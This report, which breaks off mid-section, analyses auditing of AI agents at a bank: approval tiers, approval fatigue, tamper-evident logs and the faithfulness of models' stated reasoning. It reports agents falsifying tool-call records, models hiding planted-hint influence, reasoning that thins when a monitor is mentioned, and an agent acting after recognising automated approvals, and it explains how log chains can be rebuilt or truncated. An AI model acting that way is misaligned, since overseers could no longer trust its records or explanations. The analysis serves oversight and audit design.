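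The main objection is that a call can pass every check and still be wrong. Guda and colleagues concede that their controls don't catch an agent that uses a permitted tool for an inappropriate purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also concludes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. The bank's agent is allowed to read a customer's income and to send email, but doing one after the other can disclose the income to a stranger.

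A gateway can handle some of these combinations if it keeps a record of earlier calls. For example, it could require an extra check on any outside email once the agent has opened a customer file. This works only for combinations that somebody anticipated, and only if the gateway has the relevant facts.

The objection is correct, and it supports a further check by a separate model. Letting the agent's own model decide wouldn't help, since that model also had no information that the customer had dropped the broker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a separate model to review 18 actions in a simulated day. The model let 8 actions through and escalated 10 to a person, including all 7 that exceeded the assigned task. One scenario is little evidence, but a bank could use the idea safely if the reviewing model were allowed to hold calls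 but never to release one that the rules block.

### Three tiers of approval

Someone has to decide which calls need a person. Fatouros and colleagues sort actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible work such as summaries, look-ups and sorting alerts | Nothing; the agent proceeds alone |
| 2 | Medium impact, reversible containment, draft notices to regulators, or actions that depend on the agent's confidence | An analyst's countersignature |
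| 3 | Severe, hard to reverse, binding towards a regulator, or affecting customers | Explicit approval by a named person, with a recorded justification |

In the example, a suspicious email seems to impersonate a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71. It recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, so the case goes to tier 2.

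The email to the broker belongs in tier 3, because it affected a customer and was hard to reverse. The requirement for a justification might have helped, because the approving colleague would have had to state why the broker was entitled to the information and might then have checked. She had only an "approve" button, which gave her no particular reason to consider whether the broker was entitled to it.

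The weak point is that the main agent chooses each action's approval tier, partly from the confidence and severity that agents assign to their own findings. A model shouldn't authorise its own actions, so it shouldn't decide how much approval they need either. The system logs the agent's reasons, so an auditor could find a bad choice later, but only after the email has been sent. A bank could easily avoid this by having the gateway assign tiers based on the tool and data involved.

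Fatouros and colleagues haven't tested the design in production. Their test plan sets a pass mark of 0.9 out of 1 for choosing the right tier. A system could reach that mark and still let some tier 3 actions through with too little approval, which is another reason to use fixed rules for the most serious actions.

### What an approval proves

An approval record proves that someone using a certain account clicked a button at a certain time, but not that the person made an informed decision, which depends on what they saw and how carefully they reviewed it.

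Approvers often see too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effects. A request to run an installation script looks routine, for instance, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In another 80 reports, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. (The two groups add up to more than 105, so some reports presumably belong to both.)

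The arrangement of the information may also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts about the request, the policy and the agent's earlier actions, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around their combined consequences. The comparison is useful to a bank because its gateway may already have all the facts but show them in an order that hides the problem. The participants were unpaid and recruited through social media, so a bank should repeat the test with its own staff.

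People who get many approval requests can also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that uses past approvals to learn which calls to allow could therefore be learning from approvals people gave without reading the requests.

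A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve carelessly, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose the email agent proposes 10,000 emails a year, of which 100 shouldn't go out. A perfect approver would approve 99% of them. An approver who stopped only 14 emails, all of them bad, would let the other 86 bad ones through and approve 99.9%. An auditor could hardly tell the two approvers apart by their approval rates.

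A test of how well approvers catch bad requests has to use requests that are known to be bad. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers in an Anthropic test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%, and its rate stayed flat. Anthropic used the comparison to promote that automated review, and approving code commands differs from approving emails to a customer's broker. A bank employee who answers for her decisions may well do better. But because the testers caught so few, a bank shouldn't present approvals as proof of careful review without testing its own approvers.

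*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence a firm could collect: how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, which resources and consequences the screen shows, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Approving a long email in two seconds strongly suggests that nobody read it, but a two-minute approval may only mean that the approver took a phone call.

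Its most convincing suggestion is a habituation test, in which the firm mixes wrong but harmless proposals in with the real ones, counts how many the approvers catch, and blocks any they miss before it takes effect. If the bank planted twenty such emails and an approver caught all of them, it could be 95% confident that her true catch rate was at least 86%, provided she couldn't recognise the tests. To be equally confident that the rate was at least 95%, the bank would need to plant about sixty and have her catch them all.

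*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if the tests show approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the bank's policy states. The bank should then either tell its examiners this or reduce the number of approval requests until people can read them.

### Auditing across organisations

Approvals and permissions are harder to follow once the work leaves the bank. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing authorisation methods assume a single security domain and only a few transfers of authority, and that they don't adequately limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly between firms.

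Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft addresses this with four types of record that share an identifier:

- Interaction records contain what people asked for, approved or refused.
- Action records contain what happened at the point where a call took effect.
- Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show each change in permissions, including approvals, withdrawals and expiry.

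An auditor can replay the transition records to find out what an agent was allowed to do at any given minute. The outside services log requests as they received them, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's record of them.

The draft's sample records, which Kühlewind and Birkholz offer only to illustrate the format, also show how useful this is. At 10:00 an agent adds an event to a user's calendar. At 10:01 it gives a second agent permission to send email. At 10:02 the user approves a change from reading the calendar to writing in it. All three records have the same identifier. If they came from one real run, an auditor would find that the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before it had approval, and passed on an email permission that no record shows it had. A plain list of actions would have revealed neither problem.

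They acknowledge that the design fails if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes. The design also creates a privacy problem, because the delegation chain sent with each request can reveal to a supplier which employees and agents took part. The bank could replace the chain with a meaningless code before the request leaves its systems and keep the key, but an auditor at the supplier would then need the bank's help to identify anyone.

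Adoption is uncertain. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on recording who initiated an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. The draft's September version expires in March 2027. For now, a bank that wants these records from its suppliers must require them by contract.

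## Whether the record can be trusted

All the records discussed so far are files or database rows, and somebody at the bank or one of its suppliers can usually change them. Suppose the rule requires a colleague to approve the email from the loan officer's agent, but she approved it herself and an administrator later replaced her name with a colleague's. The log would then show that the bank followed its rule. An auditor can rely on the entry only if there is some reason to believe that nobody edited it.

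### Four grades of protection

Nian and colleagues grade this protection from 0 to 3:

| Level | Protection | What someone with access could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, as in an ordinary database table | Change any entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no deletions or reordering | Switch the protection off, if they administer the storage |
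| 2 | Hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before | Change an entry and recompute everything after it |
| 3 | Digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the private key can make | Change and re-sign entries, if they hold the private key |

Levels 2 and 3 make edits detectable but don't prevent them, so the records are tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or signed records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. They also point out that signing a log later can't show that it was unaltered before then. If a bank first signs its log on the day of an audit, the signature can reveal only changes made after that.

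### A chain of three records

Sharif's draft format links the records with this formula:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record, so two systems with the same record get the same characters. SHA-256 turns those characters into a digest, and even a tiny change to the record gives a completely different digest. Hex is a way of writing the digest as 64 letters and digits. The first record has no predecessor, so its predecessor field is empty.

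Here are three records of the broker's email, with invented four-character digests. The auditor computes the last column during the check, since the log doesn't store it.

| Record | Content | prev_hash | Digest of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05, email to broker refused | Empty | 9c41 |
| 2 | 14:07, email to broker approved by employee 118 | 9c41 | e07b |
| 3 | 14:08, note added to customer's file | e07b | 3fa2 |

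Someone now changes employee 118 to employee 204 in record 2. Record 1 still gives 9c41, which matches the field in record 2. But the altered record 2 gives 52d6, while record 3 contains e07b, so the check fails at record 3.

The failure doesn't show what record 2 originally contained. It doesn't even prove that record 2 was altered, because changing the digest stored in record 3 would cause the same mismatch. Under Sharif's rules, the auditor flags the log as tampered, but the draft also lists crashes and storage faults as causes of a broken chain. A break is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove misconduct.

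The forger can also remove the mismatch by writing 52d6 into record 3. No later record contains record 3's digest, so the chain then passes the check. In a longer log, the forger must repeat this for every later record. Sharif's benchmarks imply that this takes about 0.11 milliseconds per record, so rebuilding a year's log for an agent that writes 10,000 records a day would take under seven minutes. Re-signing every record as well would take someone with the key about two hours.

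### What the chain misses

A chain can pass every check and still mislead the auditor in four situations:

- **Nobody logged the event.** If the agent sent an email through a route that bypasses the gateway, the remaining records still form a valid chain.
- **The entry was false from the start.** If the gateway wrote "approved by employee 118" when nobody had approved anything, the chain preserves the false statement perfectly.
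- **Someone cut records from the end.** Without record 3, records 1 and 2 still match. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record that contains the number of records and a combined digest. But a forger can write a new closing record, or omit it and make the session look like a crash.
- **Someone with the key rebuilt the whole log.** The new chain and signatures are valid because the forger made them in the normal way.

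*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for signed agent logs, is candid about the first of these and lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

An outside witness can catch a vendor that deletes log entries and rebuilds the chain. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package that a vendor puts inside its agent. The package writes tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a chained file, which the customer can check without a key or the vendor's permission. The project's page, *halo-record*, claims that any party can verify that nobody altered the log, without trusting whoever produced it. This claim is too strong for the file alone, since a vendor could delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain.

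Halo-record lets a witness outside the vendor's control periodically store the number of records and the latest digest. If the witness stored 1,000 records at noon and the customer later receives 960, the customer knows some are missing. If the customer receives all 1,000 but the digest at the 1,000th record no longer matches the stored one, someone altered at least one of them. Zorz points out that a witness the vendor runs itself proves nothing to the customer. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, hopes to fund the project by selling an independent witness service. Most current users of the package are engineers trying it out.

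A copy that the customer receives as the vendor writes the records gives the same protection, and it also preserves the original text. Neither helps with an event that never entered the log:

| Problem | Outside witness | Copy held by the customer | Separate log from another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event never logged | No | No | Yes, if the event passed through that system |
| False entry at the source | No | No | Yes, if that system recorded the fact in question |
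| Records cut from the end | Yes, up to the last checkpoint | Yes, up to the last delivery | Partly |
| Whole log rebuilt | Yes, up to the last checkpoint | Yes, up to the last delivery | Partly |

An hourly checkpoint leaves up to an hour of records exposed, so the bank might want one immediately after every email or payment.

### Why a second writer is necessary

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an auditor can't establish compliance from the agent's own log. For example, an agent might send two emails in March, both approved by a colleague, or it might also send a third without approval and not log it. The signed log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both. A verdict that every email had approval would be wrong in the second case. An outside witness that stores digests of the log doesn't solve this,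 because the digests cover the same two entries.

Proving a violation is easier than proving compliance. One email is enough if the agent demonstrably sent it and a complete approval log has no matching entry.

The proof assumes that the audited firm may omit actions but never invents any. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their tool calls, so this assumption is too optimistic. But false entries make the agent's own log even less reliable, so the argument for a second log still holds.

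In one of Zhao's teaching examples, the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that was not logged, the entry may have disappeared from the agent's log, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. Comparing the logs exposes the discrepancy but does not identify the sender, because the account is shared.

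*Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the program that runs the agent writes the record. It also tested how well reviewers can check such a record. Five such programs carried out fourteen tasks, and models from three vendors and a panel of people then read the records. Reviewers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records. Skill at diagnosing failures is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer would notice an altered record.

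Zhao cites a related result from the same project, in which a hash chain over the program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. The hash chain's result isn't surprising, because a chain can't detect what happened before the hashing. The outside log's result is more encouraging, but it rests on only 28 cases, all planted by the researchers.

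A bank can get a second log from the systems that receive the agent's calls. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. For the broker's email, the mail server would sign what it received. This would expose a missing or false entry about the sent message even if the bank's agent team controlled every other record. The blocked draft never reached the mail server, so the bank still depends on the gateway for records of refusals. That is a good reason for a team other than the agent's to run the gateway.

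### How good the experimental evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their case for auditable agents with three sets of results, all from tools that they developed themselves.

The 617 security findings came from a program that scanned the source code of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program classed 269 (44%) as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. These weaknesses matter for the log's integrity because an attacker who can make an agent run arbitrary commands may also be able to edit a log on the same machine.

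But the count of 617 probably overstates the number of real weaknesses. When Nian and colleagues scanned another agent platform, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. They confirmed 31 of the findings. Most of the false alarms came from OpenClaw's deliberately permissive design for extensions, so the rate may be different for the six projects. The paper reports no similar sorting for their 617 findings. It also covers no commercial systems, and a code scan can't show how a particular firm stores its logs.

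The evidence on speed is better. The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds comes from 1,000 consecutive calls through their gateway, which extracted the arguments, sent them to a checking service, looked for signs of risk and applied the policy. The delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The gateway also chained and signed its records. Hashing accounts for very little of such a delay. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a different gateway, reports 0.73 microseconds for writing a chained record. Sharif estimates one to two milliseconds for a signature and 50 to 200 milliseconds for a timestamp from an outside service, so the draft recommends requesting timestamps in batches.

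The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and even if the 48 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with missing about 6% of attacks. The false alarms could easily cost a bank more than the delay. At 10,000 calls a day, a rate of 1.2% would mean 120 interruptions for somebody to deal with.

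The remaining experiment tested what an auditor can recover when there are no logs, for example because someone pasted the agents' text into a report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key that shifts the probabilities of its word choices too slightly for a reader to notice. An auditor with all the keys moves a window along the text, scores how well each agent's pattern fits the words in the window, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting agent changes.

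In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. It also recovered fairly well which agent's passage followed which, though this isn't the same as recovering who sent messages to whom. On a harder test, which used transcripts of failed runs with all names removed, it identified the agent responsible for the failure in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases. Other methods managed at most 4.2%, but a bank still couldn't rely on this one to assign responsibility.

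The method also works only if the firm built it in beforehand and the agents' operators cooperate. Nobody has shown that it withstands attempts to remove the signal. It identifies only the author of a text, so it couldn't have shown who approved the broker's email or that the gateway had blocked an earlier draft.

### Who holds the log

When the model, gateway and tools belong to different firms, no single firm may have the whole record. The broker's email could leave records in several places:

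| Record | Who writes it | Who can hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Messages exchanged with the model | The bank's program, and perhaps the model vendor | The bank, or the vendor for its own copy |
| Blocked draft, policy decision, approval | The gateway | The bank, or the gateway's supplier if it hosts the service |
| Sent message | The mail server | The bank's IT department or its email provider |
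| Any web search run on the vendor's servers | The model vendor | The model vendor |

Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors which party writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. The contract should settle both points before the agent goes live, along with the format, the delivery time and what happens to the logs when the contract ends. Receiving copies continuously is safer than waiting for a dispute, when the buyer would have to request the evidence from a firm that may be at fault.

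Records can also be lost without bad intent. According to Kuan, Hugging Face said in its account of the July attack that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved. In another of Zhao's examples, an email has no recorded approval, but the approval server's log for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage. The auditor can't report the email as unapproved, because it may have been approved. Zhao recommends reporting the verdict as undecidable and the lost log as a separate finding.

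Sharif suggests that a bank keep two stores, a searchable one for daily work and an append-only one controlled by the compliance team or an outside auditor. Staff would compare the two every hour or every day. Giving the append-only store to the compliance team is a sensible way to catch a dishonest engineer, but it is less convincing to an outsider who suspects the bank itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any append-only log that an organisation runs within its own systems. The paper's design records digests on a blockchain, but a timestamping service or a public log could serve a similar purpose and would probably be simpler for most banks.

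The auditor should get the mail server's log directly from the IT department, not through the team that runs the agent. The public key for checking signatures should also come from someone other than the log's keeper. Otherwise, a person who rebuilt the log with a new key could supply the matching public key, and every signature would pass.

Combining logs from several firms will take some manual work for now. The individual IETF draft *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists several competing formats for signed or chained agent records. Nian and colleagues describe as an open problem how firms that each hold part of a record could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

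### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

An auditor would like the full text of both emails to the broker. But the emails contain the customer's income and debts, and data protection law generally requires the bank to keep no more personal data than it needs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't establish which privacy techniques would leave enough detail for an audit.

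Removing personal data before it reaches the model is a partial answer. In the lender's system that Guda and colleagues describe, software passes the model only the required fields, which contain less personal information, so the model's inputs and outputs are less sensitive to store. But the auditor still needs the original documents to check that the software extracted the right values. It also works less well for the bank's email agent, because the broker had asked about the details that this approach would remove.

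When Halo-record writes the log, it stores a digest of each argument and a summary stripped of anything that looks like a common type of secret or personal data. Such a filter can recognise an account number, but it would probably miss a sentence saying that the customer fell behind on payments after a divorce.

A digest can confirm a text only if a copy survives elsewhere, such as the email in the broker's inbox. Without a copy, the digest proves only that the gateway recorded a digest of something. It can't show whether the refusal was justified or how the second draft differed from the first.

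Digests don't always protect privacy. Sharif's statement that nobody can reverse a content digest to recover the original is true in practice for a long email, but not for a short, predictable value. At Sharif's figure of 0.01 milliseconds per digest, trying all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers would take about 17 minutes. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing prevents this, provided the bank deletes the random number along with the content.

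When a customer exercises the right to have data erased, and no retention duty overrides it, the bank must remove content from a log designed to reveal removals. Sharif would replace the record with a "tombstone" stating that it was deleted and why. This replacement would break the next link in the chain, so the tombstone includes the original record's digest, which the checking program accepts instead of computing one from the record. As a result, someone could change the tombstone's time or stated reason without breaking the chain. A dishonest administrator could also pass off the removal of an embarrassing record as a privacy request.

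*aiAuthZ* (2026) has a better design, in which the chain covers the decision and a digest of the content, while the encrypted content sits outside the chain. Deleting the content leaves every link intact, and the system adds an entry to record the deletion. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts content by default and lets the firm open single events, so a bank could show an auditor the broker's email without revealing other customers' messages.

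Before deleting a draft, the bank should make sure the chained record contains the result of each check and the rule version, such as "account number found, rule 7". An auditor could then still see why the gateway refused the draft, but would have to trust that the gateway had read the text correctly.

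## The model's own account of its reasons

Signatures and outside witnesses can show that nobody has changed an agent's explanation since the bank stored it, but not that the explanation was true when the model wrote it. Before using the explanation as evidence, an auditor needs to know what question it answers and how often such explanations are accurate.

### Three answers to "why"

Suppose an auditor asks why the agent sent the broker a second draft without the account number. The bank could answer in three ways:

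| Answer | For the broker's email | Where the bank finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that permitted it | Such an email may leave once a colleague approves it, and she did | Authorisation record |
| The inputs that changed the outcome | The gateway had refused the first draft | Reruns of the task with altered inputs |
| The reason the model wrote down | "The broker doesn't need the account number" | Stored reasoning |

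The policy would have permitted the second draft regardless of why the agent wrote it. The stated reason sounds like a judgement about what the broker needed. But the agent had included the number until the gateway blocked the email, so it probably removed the number because of the block.

The bank can test this by rerunning the task with simulated tools, so that no email goes out. In half of the runs, the gateway refuses the first draft because of the account number, and in the other half it reports a temporary fault. If the agent removes the number in 19 of 20 runs after a refusal but in only 1 of 20 after a fault, the refusal clearly caused the difference, though this does not establish the agent's motive. The bank needs many runs because a model's output varies. It also needs the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time of the audit.

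### Credit denials under Regulation B

The strictest legal requirement to give reasons applies when an American lender rejects an applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically. As Guda and colleagues quote the rule, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The rule doesn't cover the email to the broker, because the bank didn't refuse anyone credit, but it would apply if the agent helped to reject the mortgage application.

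In September 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a circular on lenders that use AI. The Bureau said these lenders could use the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample form only if those reasons specifically and accurately reflected what their decisions were based on. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with other guidance. Guda and colleagues point out that the accuracy requirement is in the regulation itself and that the 2026 amendments left it unchanged, so it still applies to lenders.

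A plausible explanation can easily fail this requirement. Suppose an applicant has high debts and has been in her job for eight months. The model recommends rejection and writes that her debts are too high for her income. That is true, and it is a common reason to refuse a loan. But in a test copy of the application, the model still recommends rejection when the lender lowers the debts, and it recommends approval when the lender changes the eight months to five years. Her short employment therefore decided the outcome, and a notice that names only the debts is inaccurate. It also harms the applicant, who may spend a year paying off debts and be rejected again.

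The notice can be wrong even if the lender acts in good faith. Guda and colleagues point out that if a value planted in a form field changes the decision, the lender sends out reasons that no longer match the real basis and has to be able to correct them afterwards.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is probably to let a fixed scoring rule make the decision and use the agent only to gather documents. The lender can then take its reasons for the decision from the rule's calculation, so the model's account of its reasons matters much less.

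### Planted hints

Researchers can measure how often a model's stated reasons omit the factor that drove its answer if they plant that factor themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are out of date. The design is still useful because it tests nearly the same thing that Regulation B requires, which is that the stated reasons include the factors that drove the decision.

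*Lie to Me* (2026) used planted hints on more recent models and compared the reasoning a model writes before answering with the answer itself. The gap was enormous for three of them:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Answer acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A bank that stores only what such a model says in its final answer would lose almost every acknowledgement. The high figures for the reasoning are encouraging, but they depend on how researchers count. *Lie to Me* counted 69.7% of all cases as faithful when a language model was the judge, and 82.6% with a different automated method. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appeal to someone's opinion. Hints that exert social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints that involve breaking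 a rule. This matters to the bank because a broker who writes "my client has already agreed to this" is exerting that kind of pressure.

Tests with planted hints mainly detect justifications that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two further problems. A model may need to write text to compute its answer, even though the words don't reflect the computation. It may also hide information in word choices that a reader wouldn't notice. Researchers can look for these problems by altering or rewording the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance drops.

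Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026 and found that none had reported tests for all three problems. Anthropic has consistently found some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, though less in its more powerful models. However, Davies and Bearman also cite an outside study of 18 leading models, in which Mayne and colleagues argue that models' explanations do help people predict the models' behaviour. Regulation B is concerned with individual applicants, and explanations can be useful in general and still be wrong about one of them.

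### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the most detailed recent evidence, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability here means how well a reviewer can infer what a model did, or what influenced it, from what they can see.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra carries out a task and a monitor, the model GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. The monitor sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. Some tasks contain a planted change, as in the hint experiments. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps Astra took or whether it cheated. OpenAI compares the monitor's verdicts with the known facts. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it correctly clears. If these are multiplied, a monitor that catches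 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

When given only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra wrote less reasoning, and more often wrote none or almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but persisted in two sets of tasks. One set contained health questions in which the patient had offered an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". A lender could not safely copy such reasons into a rejection notice.

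Astra's final answers to the same health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. *Lie to Me* found the opposite pattern, so a bank has to test the model it uses rather than assume that either the reasoning or the answer is always more honest.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, yet its answer was correct, so an auditor reading that log would learn nothing about how the model reached it.

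Astra could do this partly because it needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that it can solve maths problems up to 30.9 minutes long without writing out any steps, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deciding to remove an account number from an email is far easier than solving a half-hour maths problem. Most of a bank's tool calls are probably about as easy, so the model could choose them without writing down a reason.

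The results are more reassuring on harder work. OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing software, and a monitor that could see everything always detected this. Many of the worst results also come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, which a bank wouldn't do. But simply telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less. In that test, Astra attacked a decoy system as instructed, and the monitor that saw only its reasoning caught substantially fewer attacks than when Astra hadn't been told about the monitor. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

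OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, but it had little commercial reason to publish such an unflattering result. OpenAI also says that Astra respects security limits better than its predecessor, so weaker monitorability doesn't mean worse behaviour. Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning is still legible, and that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly more able to control its reasoning than an earlier version.

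### What customers can see

Most of these experiments used the model's raw reasoning, which a bank may never receive. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically gave ordinary customers a summary instead, in some cases only on request. The terms can change with each model, so a bank should check them for the version it uses.

| What the bank receives | Typical case | What a reviewer can do with it |
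|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | The bank runs an open model such as GPT-OSS itself, or has special terms | Search it and compare it with the actions |
| Summary | The bank rents a model through a vendor's interface | Follow up leads, without knowing what the summary left out |
| Nothing | The vendor withholds the reasoning, or the model wrote none | Rely on the action record and reruns |

The log should show whether the vendor withheld the model's reasoning or the model never wrote any. Otherwise, an auditor may ask the vendor for reasoning that doesn't exist.

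Vendors have reasons to withhold a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers, which all three developers now do only in part. Even professional evaluators don't always get access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing but couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's at all, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. A bank's auditor is unlikely to get more access than that unless the contract provides for it.

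The usefulness of a summary also depends on what else the reviewer has. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which reviewers tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much summaries and full reasoning helped varied substantially with the reviewers' ability and whether they could see the prompt. A bank that stores reasoning should therefore store the prompt with it.

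### Whether to log the reasoning

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends logging the model's account of its reasons. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to record reasoning traces along with inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. The traces should cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

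There is a good case for keeping a model's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. Reasoning can also show what a model had recognised before it acted. In simulated hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning shows that it had recognised the replies as automated. An investigator who saw only the request and the reply in an action log might well conclude that the agent had misunderstood. A bank that doesn't keep the reasoning can't recover it later, because asking the model again produces a new explanation.

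The case against relying on the model's account is at least as strong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, in a separate section on making agents understandable, that reasoning traces aren't always faithful. This weakens their recommendation in one respect, because a trace can't be trusted to record how retrieved information influenced a decision. Models left out this kind of influence in the hint experiments. Rerunning the model with altered inputs gives better evidence of influence.

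Bengio and colleagues also report Google's warning that attackers may target logs for the sensitive data in them. The model's reasoning could be even more sensitive than the emails, because the model may speculate about the customer's health or marriage.

Training a model in response to its stated reasons can also make those reasons less reliable as evidence. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model to avoid certain content in its reasoning can teach it to hide a bad intention without changing its behaviour. If a bank fine-tuned its agent to write explanations that auditors like, the explanations would probably please auditors more without being more accurate.

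A bank that logs the agent's reasoning should therefore give more weight to a suspicious statement than to the absence of one. If the agent wrote "remove the number so that the filter lets this through", investigators have a serious lead, which they can test against the two drafts. They learn very little from a log that contains nothing suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly concludes from the Astra results that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

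### Checking claims against the bank's own facts

Another approach is to check only the parts of the explanation that the bank can verify, without asking whether the explanation is sincere. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that an agent attach structured claims to every tool call. These state the purpose, the tool, the policy it relies on, the expected effect, the risk level, any uncertainty and any untrusted text the agent has read. The server treats the claims as unproven and compares them with facts it holds independently, including a record of the user's request.

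Each comparison leads to one of three decisions, which Zhu and Wang rank from least to most restrictive:

Allow < Review < Deny

A direct contradiction leads to denial. Missing evidence or declared uncertainty leads to review, as does any high-risk tool. The server then combines this result with the ordinary permission check and the controls on the tool's effects:

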